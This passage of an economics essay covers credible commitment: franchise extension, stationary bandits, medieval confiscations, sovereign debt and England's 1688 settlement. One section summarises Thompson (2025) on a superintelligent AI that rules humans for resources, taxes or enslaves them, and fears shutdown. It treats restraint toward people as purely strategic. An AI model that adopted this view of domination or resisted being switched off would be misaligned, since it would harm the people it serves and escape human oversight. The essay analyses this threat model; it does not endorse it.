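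Oddly, then, a rare threat is more likely than a constant one to bring democracy. The general reasoning is more secure than the exact conditions, because Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected their central proposition in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) disputes points arising from that correction.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical case is Britain, where Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The first reform followed years of riots, and the second followed rioting in Hyde Park in 1866. They also quoted Earl Grey, the prime minister in 1832, as saying he wanted reform to prevent revolution. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, found that the quotation joined remarks from two occasions. He argues that Grey used "revolution" to mean a sweeping change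 to the electoral system, not an uprising.

The reform of 1832 fits the model poorly in another way too. It left about 23 million people without the vote and an electorate of only 813,000. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters gives them no assurance about future taxes. The reform of 1867 fits better because it made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. School attendance among ten-year-olds rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War came in between.

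### Sewers or revolution?

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, object that an elite might want a wider electorate even if it has nothing to fear from the poor. When few people vote, politicians can win by doing favours for some voters and neglecting everyone else.

In a version of their example, 100 people have one unit of money each, but only 50 can vote. A public good such as a sewer would cost all 100 units and be worth 3 units to each person. One party promises to build it. The other promises to tax away everyone's money and share it among 33 voters, who would get slightly more than 3 units each. The second party wins with 33 votes out of 50, and the other 17 voters get nothing. If all 100 people could vote, 33 votes would not be enough, so both parties would promise the sewer. The 17 would each gain 3 units from a wider vote, and the 33 would lose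 almost nothing.

Lizzeri and Persico argue that British spending fits this account. Poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century, which does not fit well with the theory that extending the vote brings redistribution. Local government's share of public spending grew from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the growth paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. The rich had a selfish reason to want these, because cholera spread from poor districts to wealthy ones. Lizzeri and Persico also doubt that revolution was likely. Prince Albert wrote "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke" after a mass demonstration by the Chartists, a working-class movement for the vote, fizzled out in 1848.

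Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may have helped bring about reform, and that direct taxes and transfers to the poor rose towards the end of the century. Aidt, Leon and colleagues go further in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. They find, using evidence from nineteenth-century Europe, Africa and the 1832 reform, that credible threats of revolution systematically led governments to reform before one could happen.

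Their finding counters the claim that the threats did not matter, but it does not show that elites chose the vote over money because no one would have believed a promise of more money later. A frightened government might give people the vote just because they were demanding it. Some governments may not have been choosing carefully. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman's study of every democratization from 1800 to 2015, includes rulers who deliberately chose reform, such as Frederick VII of Denmark in 1848, but finds that most cases were messier.

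### Promises that need no enforcer

Acemoglu shows that no outside party can enforce a sovereign's promise, which is nearly true by definition. This does not mean that the sovereign will break the promise after others have relied on it. Acemoglu also shows that a ruler who expects to go on collecting taxes may restrain himself.

South Korea's first leaders, Syngman Rhee and Park Chung-hee, were dictators, and no one in the country could have held them to a promise. Yet they mostly left private property alone, and people invested. Acemoglu does not explain why they held back.

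Germany under Bismarck had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, yet its rulers introduced a welfare state without giving up control of the government. Acemoglu and Robinson think workers could believe in future payments because they were well enough organised to cause trouble in any year. Such an arrangement is self-enforcing, meaning that each side finds it worthwhile to keep without an outside enforcer, but it protects people only while they remain able to cause trouble.

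Handing over power depends on the same kind of support. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that an elite can never take the vote back, on the grounds that doing so would be costly once people have formed political parties. In France, the revolution of 1848 brought the vote to all men. Two years later new restrictions took it away from 2.8 million of them, and there was no court above the French state to restore it. In 1851 Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup.

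## Can self-interest and reputation keep an unchecked enforcer to its word?

The ruler in the grain example takes the whole harvest because there is only one harvest. A ruler who expects more harvests may keep his promise, because subjects he has robbed will plant less. This could explain why South Korea's dictators mostly left private property alone. The same reasoning could also apply to a machine, but only if it wanted something people produce.

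### One large seizure or many small taxes

Suppose a ruler can either seize everything his subjects have or levy a moderate tax every year. If he seizes everything, he gets *S* that year but only *s* in each later year, because his subjects expect him to do it again and produce little. The tax brings in *T* every year.

His choice depends on how much he cares about the future. His discount factor, *δ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much he values a gain next year relative to the same gain now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payment of 100 is worth 90 to him if it comes next year and 81 if it comes the year after. The moderate tax is worth *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *δ*). Seizing everything is worth *S* now and *s* in every later year, or *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). So restraint pays when

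*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If an enforcer can either seize 100 once or collect 30 every year, how patient he must be to keep his word depends on what he could still get after the seizure.

| Yearly income after seizing everything (*s*) | Lowest discount factor at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 5 | 70/95, or about 0.74 |
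| 25 | 70/75, or about 0.93 |
| 30 or more | None |

In the last row, the ruler's income every year after the robbery is at least as high as it would have been without it, and he also has the loot, so no amount of patience will restrain him. In the grain example, he can take 30 once, after which the subject stops investing and he gets nothing, or he can take 10 every year. If she has a fresh 10 units to invest each year, he keeps his promise when his discount factor is at least two thirds.

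This calculation assumes that subjects will hold back after a seizure. But once the ruler has robbed them, both sides would gain from a fresh start. If he expects them to forgive him quickly, *s* is close to *T* and he has little reason to behave. Acemoglu shows that if people ignore the past altogether when deciding what to do, the ruler takes everything each time and nobody produces for the market.

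The arrangement also fails if everyone knows when the ruler's reign will end. In his final year, he has no later taxes to lose, so he will take everything, and the subject won't invest that year. He then has nothing to lose by robbing her the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. So the arrangement can work only if the end date is unknown, though everyone may know that the reign will end some day.

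### Bandits who settle down

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why people might be better off under a dictator than under no government. He imagined a country with no government, where "roving bandits" compete to steal. A gang gains nothing by leaving a village its seed corn if another gang takes the corn the next week. Each gang therefore takes all it can, and the villagers stop producing much.

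A bandit and his victims can both do better if he settles down, drives off other bandits and collects taxes. This "stationary bandit" has what Olson called an encompassing interest in his subjects' prosperity. He takes a share of what they produce, so he gains when they produce more, but only in proportion to his share. If he taxes output at 30 percent, a road that adds 10 to output brings him 3. He gains by building it if it costs less than 3, but he won't build it if it costs 5, even though the country as a whole would gain.

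Olson also saw that this interest disappears when a ruler expects to lose power soon. Suppose an orchard is worth 100 and brings in 10 a year in tax. Leaving discounting aside, a ruler who expects to last eight more years would collect only 80 in tax, so he gains more by confiscating the orchard. One who expects to last twenty years would leave it alone. Dictators are also uncertain who will succeed them. Olson concluded that autocracies would rarely perform well economically for more than a generation.

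Acemoglu adds this danger to the discount factor. If a ruler has a probability *q* of losing power each year, he values the future at *δ*(1 − *q*) instead of *δ*. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 is patient enough for the first row of the table above, but a 30 percent chance of losing power each year lowers the figure to about 0.67, and he seizes everything. So a ruler can become more dangerous when his position becomes less secure. This assumes that his behavior does not affect his chance of keeping power. If his subjects would overthrow him only for robbing them, the threat of overthrow would restrain him.

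A long reign does not guarantee restraint either. Kim Il Sung governed North Korea for more than four decades and passed power to his son, but he never reversed the policies that kept it poor. Under Olson's theory, a ruler this secure should want a richer country to tax. If Acemoglu is right that the leaders feared reform, this simple calculation about tax revenue is incomplete, because a ruler may prefer a small income he can keep to a larger one that helps his opponents.

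### A harvest too large to resist

The calculation so far treats the harvest as fixed, but the people who most need a ruler's promise are deciding how much to invest. If they trust him and invest more, he has more to gain by breaking his word. In Acemoglu's model, a ruler who seizes everything gets nothing more from the market afterwards. With *s* = 0, the condition implies that he keeps his promise only if the tax is at least a fraction 1 − *δ* of what he could seize.

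With the earlier numbers for this model, a citizen who invests fully produces 1 unit and leaves the market if the tax exceeds 0.3. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.65 will seize the whole unit unless the tax is at least 0.35, so no tax is acceptable to both of them.

They can reach a bargain if she invests less. If she produces 0.65, the ruler needs a tax of only about 0.23. Her costs are lower too, so she will pay up to about 0.24. With these numbers, a bargain can hold only if output is between 0.5 and 0.8, so people have to produce less than they could.

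But each citizen may not want to limit her own investment. If the tax is a fixed sum, she keeps everything she produces beyond it, so she invests as much as she can. When every citizen does this, the total harvest is so large that the ruler would rather seize it than keep the bargain. A tax on each additional unit discourages them from investing so much. Acemoglu shows that such a tax, which economists usually regard as wasteful, may be necessary to sustain the bargain.

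He also found that giving citizens more bargaining power lowers output. In the example, the ruler would choose an output of 0.8, the highest at which the bargain holds, but the citizens would choose 0.65 because they pay the full cost of any further investment and the ruler needs a larger tax as the harvest grows. A society that became much richer without paying its protector more would have a similar problem, because the protector would have a growing reason to break its promise after people had relied on it.

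### Kings who found other lenders

North and Weingast thought that rulers very rarely made their promises credible through good behaviour alone, because they eventually ran short of money and broke agreements. Medieval kings generally paid their debts, but they sometimes turned on a group of lenders after finding a more plentiful source of funds. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a crusading order that had become a major lender, in similar circumstances.

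Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, analysed such relationships as self-enforcing agreements, in which the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement. This remedy is weak if the king can easily replace that party. Veitch roughly estimates from a tax in 1274 that the Jews of England then had no more than £6,000. Italian merchants bought more than £23,000 worth of English wool in a typical year.

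But much of the confiscation had happened by 1274. Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, dates its start to the reign of Edward's father, Henry III, who demanded a third of the Jews' movable property in 1239. Further heavy taxes followed, and Edward expelled the by then impoverished community in 1290.

Barzel also explains that earlier kings had protected Jewish lenders because taxing their business was worth more than taking their money once. The church forbade Christians to charge one another interest, and English kings mostly enforced the ban. Jews could charge Christians interest, usually about 43 percent a year, and the king taxed the profits. By one estimate, these taxes brought in about £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century, a seventh of royal revenue, although the true share was probably smaller. A king who seized the loans would have become the creditor and could not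 have charged interest without breaking the ban himself.

The Italians made this arrangement less valuable by competing with the Jewish lenders, which limited how much tax the king could collect from those lenders, and by giving him another source of loans. In the earlier example, if the yearly tax fell from 30 to 20 while *s* stayed at 5, the discount factor at which restraint becomes worthwhile would rise from 0.74 to 0.84. It would rise further if the new lenders also increased *s*.

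Barzel admits that his evidence is spotty, and he could not explain why the Italians did not fear the same treatment. The calculation also leaves out hatred of Jews, which seems to have influenced the expulsion. But the king's treatment of converts fits his theory well. When a Jew converted to Christianity, the king confiscated his property. A convert could no longer charge interest, so the king no longer gained by protecting him.

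Kings also broke promises under the strain of major wars. North and Weingast note a long history of this and argue that a ruler who might not survive a war cares little about losing next year's loans. Barzel objects that war does not always make a ruler impatient, because he may have started it when he found he could borrow cheaply. This objection applies better to a ruler who chooses to attack than to one fighting for survival. A promise that depends on the ruler's patience is likely to be weakest in an emergency, when his subjects may need it most.

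### A bad reputation and a savings account

Bulow and Rogoff (1988) proved in *Sovereign Debt* that, under fairly general conditions, the threat of being refused future loans cannot by itself support any foreign lending to a small country, even though it seems to give the government a good reason to repay.

Suppose a country borrows in bad years and repays in good ones, at 5 percent interest, and lenders never let its debt exceed 100. When the debt reaches 100, the country defaults and opens a savings account abroad that also pays 5 percent. In a year when it would have paid off 20 of the debt, it deposits 20 instead. In a year when it would have borrowed that 20 again, it withdraws the money. It never needs to withdraw more than it has saved, because the lenders would never have let its debt rise above 100.

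The savings account evens out the country's income just as well as the loan did, and the country is 5 better off every year because it no longer pays interest on 100. Lenders can foresee the default, so they will not let the debt get that high. The country would default at any lower limit for the same reason, so no one lends to it at all. Bulow and Rogoff's proof also covers countries with unpredictable incomes, which can buy insurance abroad by paying in advance.

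This is another form of the last row of the earlier table. The country is at least as well off in each later year as it would have been with a good reputation, so patience gives it no reason to repay. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that actual lending must depend on what creditors can do to a defaulter, such as seizing its assets abroad or obstructing its trade.

Bulow and Rogoff's proof relies on foreign banks keeping their promises to depositors, which they assume courts in the banks' countries will enforce. The defaulting government therefore benefits from court enforcement against its bank, even though no court can make the government repay its own debts.

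Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, agreed that a reputation for repaying loans cannot support lending by itself. But a government that cheats its lenders may also lose the trust of other people it deals with. In their model, a government has a continuing relationship with workers as well as lenders, and fear of damaging its relationship with the workers can make it repay its debts. Lending still collapses if the benefits of that relationship eventually become small.

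A ruler will usually find it harder to replace his farmers than his lenders. He can put stolen gold in a foreign bank, but he loses future harvests if his farmers stop planting. Bulow and Rogoff's result therefore suggests that subjects are less safe when their ruler can invest stolen wealth elsewhere, but it does not imply that every ruler will rob them.

### Is an enforcer who can steal worth having?

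People may still want an enforcer whose own promises are unreliable, because he can make them keep their promises to one another. *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions* (Aldashev and Zanarone, 2014) models this choice with a worker, an employer and an armed ruler. The worker makes an effort, and the employer is then supposed to pay her. The ruler can punish an employer who refuses to pay, but he can also steal from both.

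Suppose the wage is 10, which just compensates the worker for his effort, and the ruler can take half of anything in his territory. He already takes half of the employer's revenue in tax, so only the wage is left for him to steal from. If anyone cheats, production collapses for good. Together, the ruler, the employer and the worker value the future of the arrangement at 12.

If the ruler does not enforce contracts, the employer is tempted to keep the wage of 10, and the ruler is tempted to steal half of it. These temptations total 15, more than the 12 they would lose in the future by cheating, so the arrangement fails. If the ruler punishes employers who cheat, the employer pays the wage to avoid punishment. The future loss then has to outweigh only the ruler's temptation to steal 5, and the arrangement holds.

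The ruler also has to pay soldiers and jailers to punish people. If jailing the employer would cost him more than the arrangement's future is worth to him, he won't do it, and the employer has no reason to fear him. Aldashev and Zanarone therefore find that people do better with the ruler as enforcer when he can punish cheaply, and with private arrangements when he can't. In the version published in 2017, they write that as his power grows, he is less tempted to neglect enforcement but more tempted to steal.

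In both arrangements being compared, however, the ruler is already there and able to steal. Without a ruler, the only temptation in the example would be the employer's 10, which is less than 12, so the worker and the employer could have relied on each other without any enforcer. The model therefore helps people decide how to use an armed ruler they already have, but anyone thinking of building a guardian AI has to decide whether to create one at all. The example also leaves out the possibility that, without a ruler, some other armed group might arrive.

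Aldashev and Zanarone also predict that better courts will make a country richer only if something limits the ruler's power to seize property. Among 60 former colonies, they found that better courts went with higher incomes only where they expected property to be more secure. This supports the prediction weakly, because even there the association fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

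### A superintelligent tax collector

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies the same economics to an AI that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. In Thompson's example, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. The AI buys the zinc if a government can punish theft and would rather do so than accept the loss. Thompson then considers an AI that no government can punish.

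In his first case, other AIs of equal strength control neighbouring areas. If the local AI steals all the zinc, people move some of their production to a rival's area, so a patient AI takes only part of the zinc each year. In his second case, a single AI rules everyone, so people cannot move their production out of its reach. But they produce less if it robs them, so it has an encompassing interest in their output, like Olson's stationary bandit. In both cases, restraint is in the AI's interest under the condition derived at the start of this section, *δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

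Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can survive as a backup copy. But an AI that could live for a long time might still be as impatient as a king losing a war if it feared that a rival would displace it or its makers would switch it off. Thompson also suggests that an AI might limit its own powers, for instance by fixing a tax schedule, to encourage people to produce more. He doesn't explain what would make the AI keep to the schedule once they had done so.

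His third case gives the AI only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs are competing for the same zinc. He adapts a model by the economist Peter Leeson of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. People mine only as much zinc as they need for themselves, which leaves little to steal. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance, and people then mine what they owe. Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 6. The AI then pays in advance if its discount factor over the waiting period is at least 0.6.

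Thompson calls this the bleakest case, but by the payoffs in his model, people do better here than under the AI that taxes them every year. They receive the full price for their zinc because he now lets them decide how much to mine before the AI acts, while in the previous case he gave them no choices. An AI that could force people to mine would remove this advantage. It might also take back the payment, unless they had already used it up.

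### What the AI wants from people

None of this restrains an AI that gains nothing from human output. Thompson thinks a superintelligent AI would still want people's zinc because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others. The AI might mine zinc more efficiently than people do but prefer to spend its time on interstellar engineering.

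The argument from comparative advantage is convincing if the AI can do only a limited amount of work. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him because she cannot copy herself to do the typing. But an AI might be able to build enough computers and robots for both mining and engineering. People also take up land and energy that the AI could use for other things. Comparative advantage implies that people could usefully do some task, but not that their work would be worth more to the AI than the resources they need to stay alive.

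Suppose human miners pay the AI 30 a year in tax, but robots working the same land would bring it 40 a year after paying for themselves. Then *s* is 40 and *T* is 30, so restraint is never the more profitable choice. Patience makes matters worse for the miners in this case, because a more patient AI puts a higher value on the extra 10 every year. Thompson's argument that a machine would be patient is therefore reassuring only if people remain more profitable than whatever could replace them. He suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to stop harming them as a side effect of its work, but they would need something it wanted.

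Even if the AI needs people, it would hold back only to tax them more profitably. The patient ruler in the first example takes 30 every year for ever, and he would take more if that didn't reduce later harvests. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would feed them, educate them and treat their illnesses if this increased what it could extract from them. He takes some comfort that such an AI would have no reason for "gratuitous cruelty", though it would have a reason for cruelty that made people work harder.

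Human rights are supposed to protect people whether or not anyone profits from it. An AI that cared only about zinc would gain nothing by protecting someone too old or ill to work, or by letting people criticise it, unless mistreating them would make others produce less.

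## Did England's settlement of 1688 make the Crown's promises credible?

A ruler who would gain by breaking his promises may still keep them if other people can stop him. The best-known example is England after 1688, when James II lost his throne and Parliament limited his successor's power. By 1697 the government owed nearly £17 million, about seventeen times its debt in 1688. North and Weingast argued that people lent so much because the Crown could no longer easily cheat them. Other researchers have since tested this argument against interest rates, property returns, tax records and the wording of the laws, and have confirmed only part of it.

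### Kings who did not repay

When the Stuarts came to the English throne in 1603, people expected a king to fund the government from rents on his own land, customs duties and feudal payments. Parliament usually granted him taxes only for wars and other emergencies. In 1617 James I received £450,000 and spent £486,000. Kings covered such gaps by selling land, which reduced their future rents, and James's son Charles I sold the last of the Crown's land.

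James I and Charles I also borrowed under threat. In 1617 James raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 percent without asking the lenders, who got their money back in 1628. When Charles demanded another loan in 1626, he imprisoned some of the leading people who refused or forced them into service abroad.

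James I offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. The buyers were paying partly for rarity, but once they had paid, James could gain by selling more. By 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 Charles I went further and seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

The courts gave these people little protection. The king paid the judges and could dismiss them, as James did with Chief Justice Coke and Charles with Chief Justice Crew after they ruled against the Crown. The Star Chamber, a royal court, could also reverse some judgments that the king disliked.

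Charles I tried to rule without Parliament in the 1630s, but he ran short of money, and civil war broke out in 1642. Parliament's side won and executed him in 1649. Its leaders could not make a republic work, and his son Charles II took the throne in 1660. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying over £1 million of short-term loans. He converted them into long-term loans, but the Crown still owed much of the interest in 1688.

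In the 1680s the Crown tried to control Parliament by controlling its elections. It gave many towns new charters that took the vote away from its opponents. In the mid-1680s these towns elected 104 members of Parliament, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the main opposition party.

Charles's Catholic brother, James II, became king in 1685 and soon turned on his own supporters as well. The birth of his son in 1688 made a line of Catholic kings likely. That November, James's Protestant son-in-law, William of Orange, landed a Dutch army in the west of England with English encouragement and money and marched to London, as Merchants and Mechanics' *Economic Ideology and the Glorious Revolution* (2018) describes. James fled, and Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary. It set out their powers in the Bill of Rights of 1689 and added further conditions in the Act of Settlement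 of 1701.

### Taking away the means to cheat

North and Weingast doubted that good behaviour alone could make a ruler credible, so they looked for what had prevented the king from breaking his promises.

Parliament constrained the Crown mainly through control of its money. The Crown could not raise new taxes or change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent, and Parliament gained the right to audit the Crown's spending. Parliament also set aside a particular tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, so the king did not decide every year whether to pay.

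In 1694 the government sought a new loan and invited the subscribers to form a company, the Bank of England, to manage the government's debts. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payments too, and the government would have found it hard to use the rest of its loan. Investors took up a third of the loan on the first day and all of it within a fortnight.

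The courts also constrained the king. Judges now held their posts during good behaviour, so he could no longer dismiss one for an unwelcome ruling. Removing a judge required a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses of Parliament. The king also knew that his opponents had removed two of his predecessors in forty years, and that violating the Bill of Rights might provoke them to do it again.

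In return, Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue to run the government, which allowed William to fight a major war against France. The arrangement gave him fewer ways to break his promises and also less reason to, because a king with a large and regular income has more to lose by falling out with the people who supply it.

### Why Parliament did not rob people itself

North and Weingast did not think members of Parliament were more virtuous than kings, so their argument relied partly on the number of veto players, people or bodies that can each block a change in law or policy. Only the Crown could propose spending, only the Commons could grant the money, and the Lords had to agree. Anyone who wanted a favour at public expense had to win over all three, and the courts might still object.

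Suppose the Crown, the Commons and the Lords would each agree to a particular seizure of property with a probability of one half, independently of one another. All three would agree only one time in eight. But if the same group controls all three, they will probably all agree or all refuse, so the probability that all three agree stays close to one half. The protection from requiring all three to consent therefore depends on their having different interests.

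North and Weingast gave other reasons why Parliament might hold back. In 1641 it had abolished the Star Chamber and dismantled much of the machinery that kings had used to enforce monopolies. Many people would have opposed rebuilding it, since whoever controlled it next might use it against them. The Whigs also had many supporters in business who wanted the government to leave the courts alone. But a later Parliament with different supporters might not hold back.

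### Seventeen times the debt

North and Weingast looked for evidence in the market for government loans, because lenders have money at stake when they judge whether a government will repay.

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1714 | 6.2 | 36.2 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 |

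Inflation does not explain the debt's growth, since prices were slightly lower in 1750 than in 1688. The debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national product in 1688 to about 40 percent in 1697.

Interest rates fell over the same period. The government paid 14 percent on a long-term loan in 1693, between 6 and 8 percent in the late 1690s, 5 percent in 1721 and 3 percent in 1731. A government that suddenly wants to borrow far more normally has to pay a higher rate. The English government borrowed more at lower rates, so North and Weingast inferred that lenders trusted it more than before.

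The growth in debt is better evidence than the fall in rates. The rate series starts in 1693, five years after the Revolution and in the middle of a war, so William, not James, paid the 14 percent. Before the Revolution, the Crown had paid anything from 6 to 30 percent on small short-term loans. The rate took nearly forty years to reach 3 percent, and much else had changed by then.

*Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) compares the cost of British government debt from 1690 to 1790 with borrowing costs abroad. British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. They moved with Dutch rates, although the Dutch had no revolution in 1688. Britain also did not borrow more cheaply than European countries whose governments protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh concluded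 that financial markets do not reward this kind of reform in the short run.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replied that the interest rate is a poor measure of trust. Charging a distrusted borrower a higher rate also gives him more to gain by defaulting, so it is safer to lend him less, for a shorter time, or not at all. Before 1693, no one would willingly make English kings a long-term loan, so there is no earlier rate on voluntary long-term loans to compare with later ones. By 1715, the government had nearly £30 million of long-term debt.

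Cox also separated long-term loans from short-term ones. The long-term rate fell from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699, as one might expect when lenders begin to trust a new kind of borrower. Short-term rates fell less, from about 10 percent in the early 1690s to between 7 and 9 percent by the end of the decade. His argument seems right about the amount of lending. William's war explains why he wanted so much money but not why people lent it to him, since James I had also wanted money and had to threaten people to get it.

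### A king on a short leash

Lenders also care whether a government has enough income to repay them. Tax receipts averaged about £1.5 million a year between 1665 and 1685. They had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. This revenue could support a larger debt even if the king was no more honest than before. But Parliament had to agree to these taxes, and it had often refused the Stuarts.

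Cox thinks Parliament became more generous because it granted taxes for shorter periods. Charles II and James II had received the customs duties for life. William III received them for six months, then another six months, then one year, four years and five years. Parliament therefore had to trust him only until each grant expired.

Cox measured the length of this leash. Suppose Parliament can end a yearly revenue of *T* after *n* years, and the king also has a permanent revenue of *P*. If the king discounts future money at a yearly rate *r*, the threat to end the revenue is worth

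*T*(1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>/(*P* + *T*)

as a share of his income. William and Mary received about £2.90 million a year, of which Cox counts £0.69 million as permanent. That leaves £2.21 million that Parliament could end within a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the threat was worth about £2.01 million, or 69 percent of their income. For James II the figure was only 7 percent.

Parliament gained control of borrowing too. In the last years of Charles II and under James II, it authorised loans worth about 5 percent of the Crown's income each year. This rose to 75 percent in the first years of William and Mary's reign and was still 46 percent in 1699 and 1700, after the war had ended. Lenders had a recent reason to want Parliament's approval, because when Charles II stopped his repayments in 1672, he defaulted on loans he had taken out alone but not on those Parliament had authorised.

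William resisted giving Parliament power over his borrowing until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of his grants of customs duties was about to end. A king who could borrow without Parliament's consent could spend the money first and then make Parliament choose between raising taxes and letting the country default.

North and Weingast thought that Parliament protected lenders because it could veto a default. Cox objects that a veto cannot prevent a default when the money runs out. If the tax set aside for a loan brings in too little, the government will default unless it raises more, so anyone who can block the new tax can cause a default. On his account, Parliament could veto new debts, which gave it a chance to make sure that it was willing to pay for them.

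Cox also doubts that kings kept their word because they were afraid of losing the throne. Removing a king is dangerous, so Parliament would do it only as a last resort. Even cutting off his money could lose a war if his troops were already in the field. Parliament eventually began to treat every act of the king as done on a minister's advice, and threatened to withhold money unless the minister resigned. Because Parliament could remove a minister without risking civil war, a king had more reason to take this threat seriously.

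### What the new laws added

If Cox is right, the yearly struggle over money constrained the king more than the laws of 1689 and 1701 did. Murrell (2017), in *Design and evolution in institutional development*, supports this view. He examined the two laws clause by clause to see whether each rule was new, whether it lasted and whether it mattered to property or public finance.

The Bill of Rights contained fifteen measures. By Murrell's count, nine restated existing law and three extended it slightly. Of the three new measures, two concerned religion and the third required Parliament's consent for a standing army in peacetime. William defied this rule in the 1690s until Parliament used its control over taxes to stop him, a method an earlier Parliament had used in the 1670s. He then kept some troops abroad, where the rule did not apply.

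Five of the Act of Settlement's nine measures were new, and four of those five did not last. One of these four would have barred anyone with a paid post under the king from sitting in the House of Commons, and Britain could not have had the kind of prime minister it has today.

The protection of judges was the only measure in the two laws that was formally new, lasted and had much to do with economic promises. Even this was less of a change than North and Weingast suggested. Rulers had appointed judges on condition of good behaviour in 57 of the previous 70 years. The clause did not take effect until 1714, and until 1761 a new monarch could decline to reappoint a judge. It did not cover the Lord Chancellor, whose court handled many property cases, or the local justices of the peace, who could imprison people awaiting trial.

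Murrell's evidence counts against the idea that the people who wrote these laws designed a new constitution, but not against Cox's account, in which the main changes were in how Parliament used powers it already had. Parliament's old right to refuse taxes restrained William more than it had restrained James because Parliament now used it every few months or years.

### Landowners, lenders and Whigs

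It is still unclear why Parliament wanted to repay the debt. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, points out that most members of Parliament owned land, while very few represented the London financiers who held most of the debt. The government taxed land partly to pay these lenders, so the landowners in Parliament could have lowered their own taxes by defaulting.

Suppose a Parliament has 100 members, of whom 70 are landowners and 30 are lenders. If they vote only on the debt, the landowners win and the country defaults. But suppose 25 of the landowners care more about keeping out a Catholic king than about their taxes. These landowners can agree to vote for repayment if the lenders support them on religion and foreign policy. Together the two groups have 55 votes, so the government pays its debts even though lenders are a minority.

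This bargain also depends on a promise, because a landowner may be tempted to vote for default once he has the policy he wanted. Stasavage argues that the Whigs could enforce such a bargain because their leaders had ways of making members vote with the party. If he is right, lenders should have trusted the government more when the Whigs were strong. He tracked interest rates on government debt between 1688 and 1720 and found that the government's credibility varied with which party controlled the Commons, the Lords and the ministries.

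Control of the government changed only a few times in those years, and wars also affected interest rates, so the effect of party is difficult to isolate. But the finding fits poorly with the idea that the laws of 1689 were enough to make the Crown's promises credible, because the same laws applied whichever party was in power.

Stasavage concludes that several veto players make promises more credible on average but are neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility. A single assembly could protect lenders if they held a majority in it, and several assemblies would not protect lenders if landowners controlled them all. In France in 1715, for example, one proposal to limit the king's power was meant to make it easier to repudiate his debts, because his creditors would have had little influence in a representative assembly.

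The same reasoning applies to the Bank of England, because its privileges came from a law and a later law could revoke them. The Bank could protect lenders only while they or their allies could block such a revocation.

### Was other property safer too?

North and Weingast also argued that the promise to repay lenders was part of a larger commitment to protect private rights. Their evidence was mostly the growth of banks and of trade in private securities. For example, sales of one type of short-dated security rose from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million a year in the early 1710s.

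The economic historian Gregory Clark tested the broader claim in 1996. Suppose a field earns 5 a year, and investors want a 5 percent return from a safe investment. They will pay 100 for the field if it is safe from seizure. If they think the king has a 2 percent chance of seizing it each year, they will want a return of about 7 percent and will pay only about 71. If the Revolution removed that risk, the price should have risen by about 40 percent and the return fallen from about 7 percent to 5.

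Clark looked for such a change in the returns on land, houses, tithes and other property that charities held between 1540 and 1837. According to Murrell, Clark found that 1688 had little effect on returns and concluded that political events barely affected the private economy throughout the seventeenth century.

Land values do fall when the danger is serious. Clark's later chapter *Institutions* describes a district near Ghent where war had cut the price of land to less than a fifth of its 1550s level by the 1580s. But armies also burn crops and drive away tenants. A small risk that a king would seize a field would be much harder to detect in land prices.

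Cox also argues that a greedy king probably had little interest in the property of charities, so their returns might have stayed the same even if merchants were in danger. He suggests looking instead at rights that people had to obtain from the Crown or Parliament, such as the right to build a toll road. A king could sell a road builder this right and later sell someone else a competing one.

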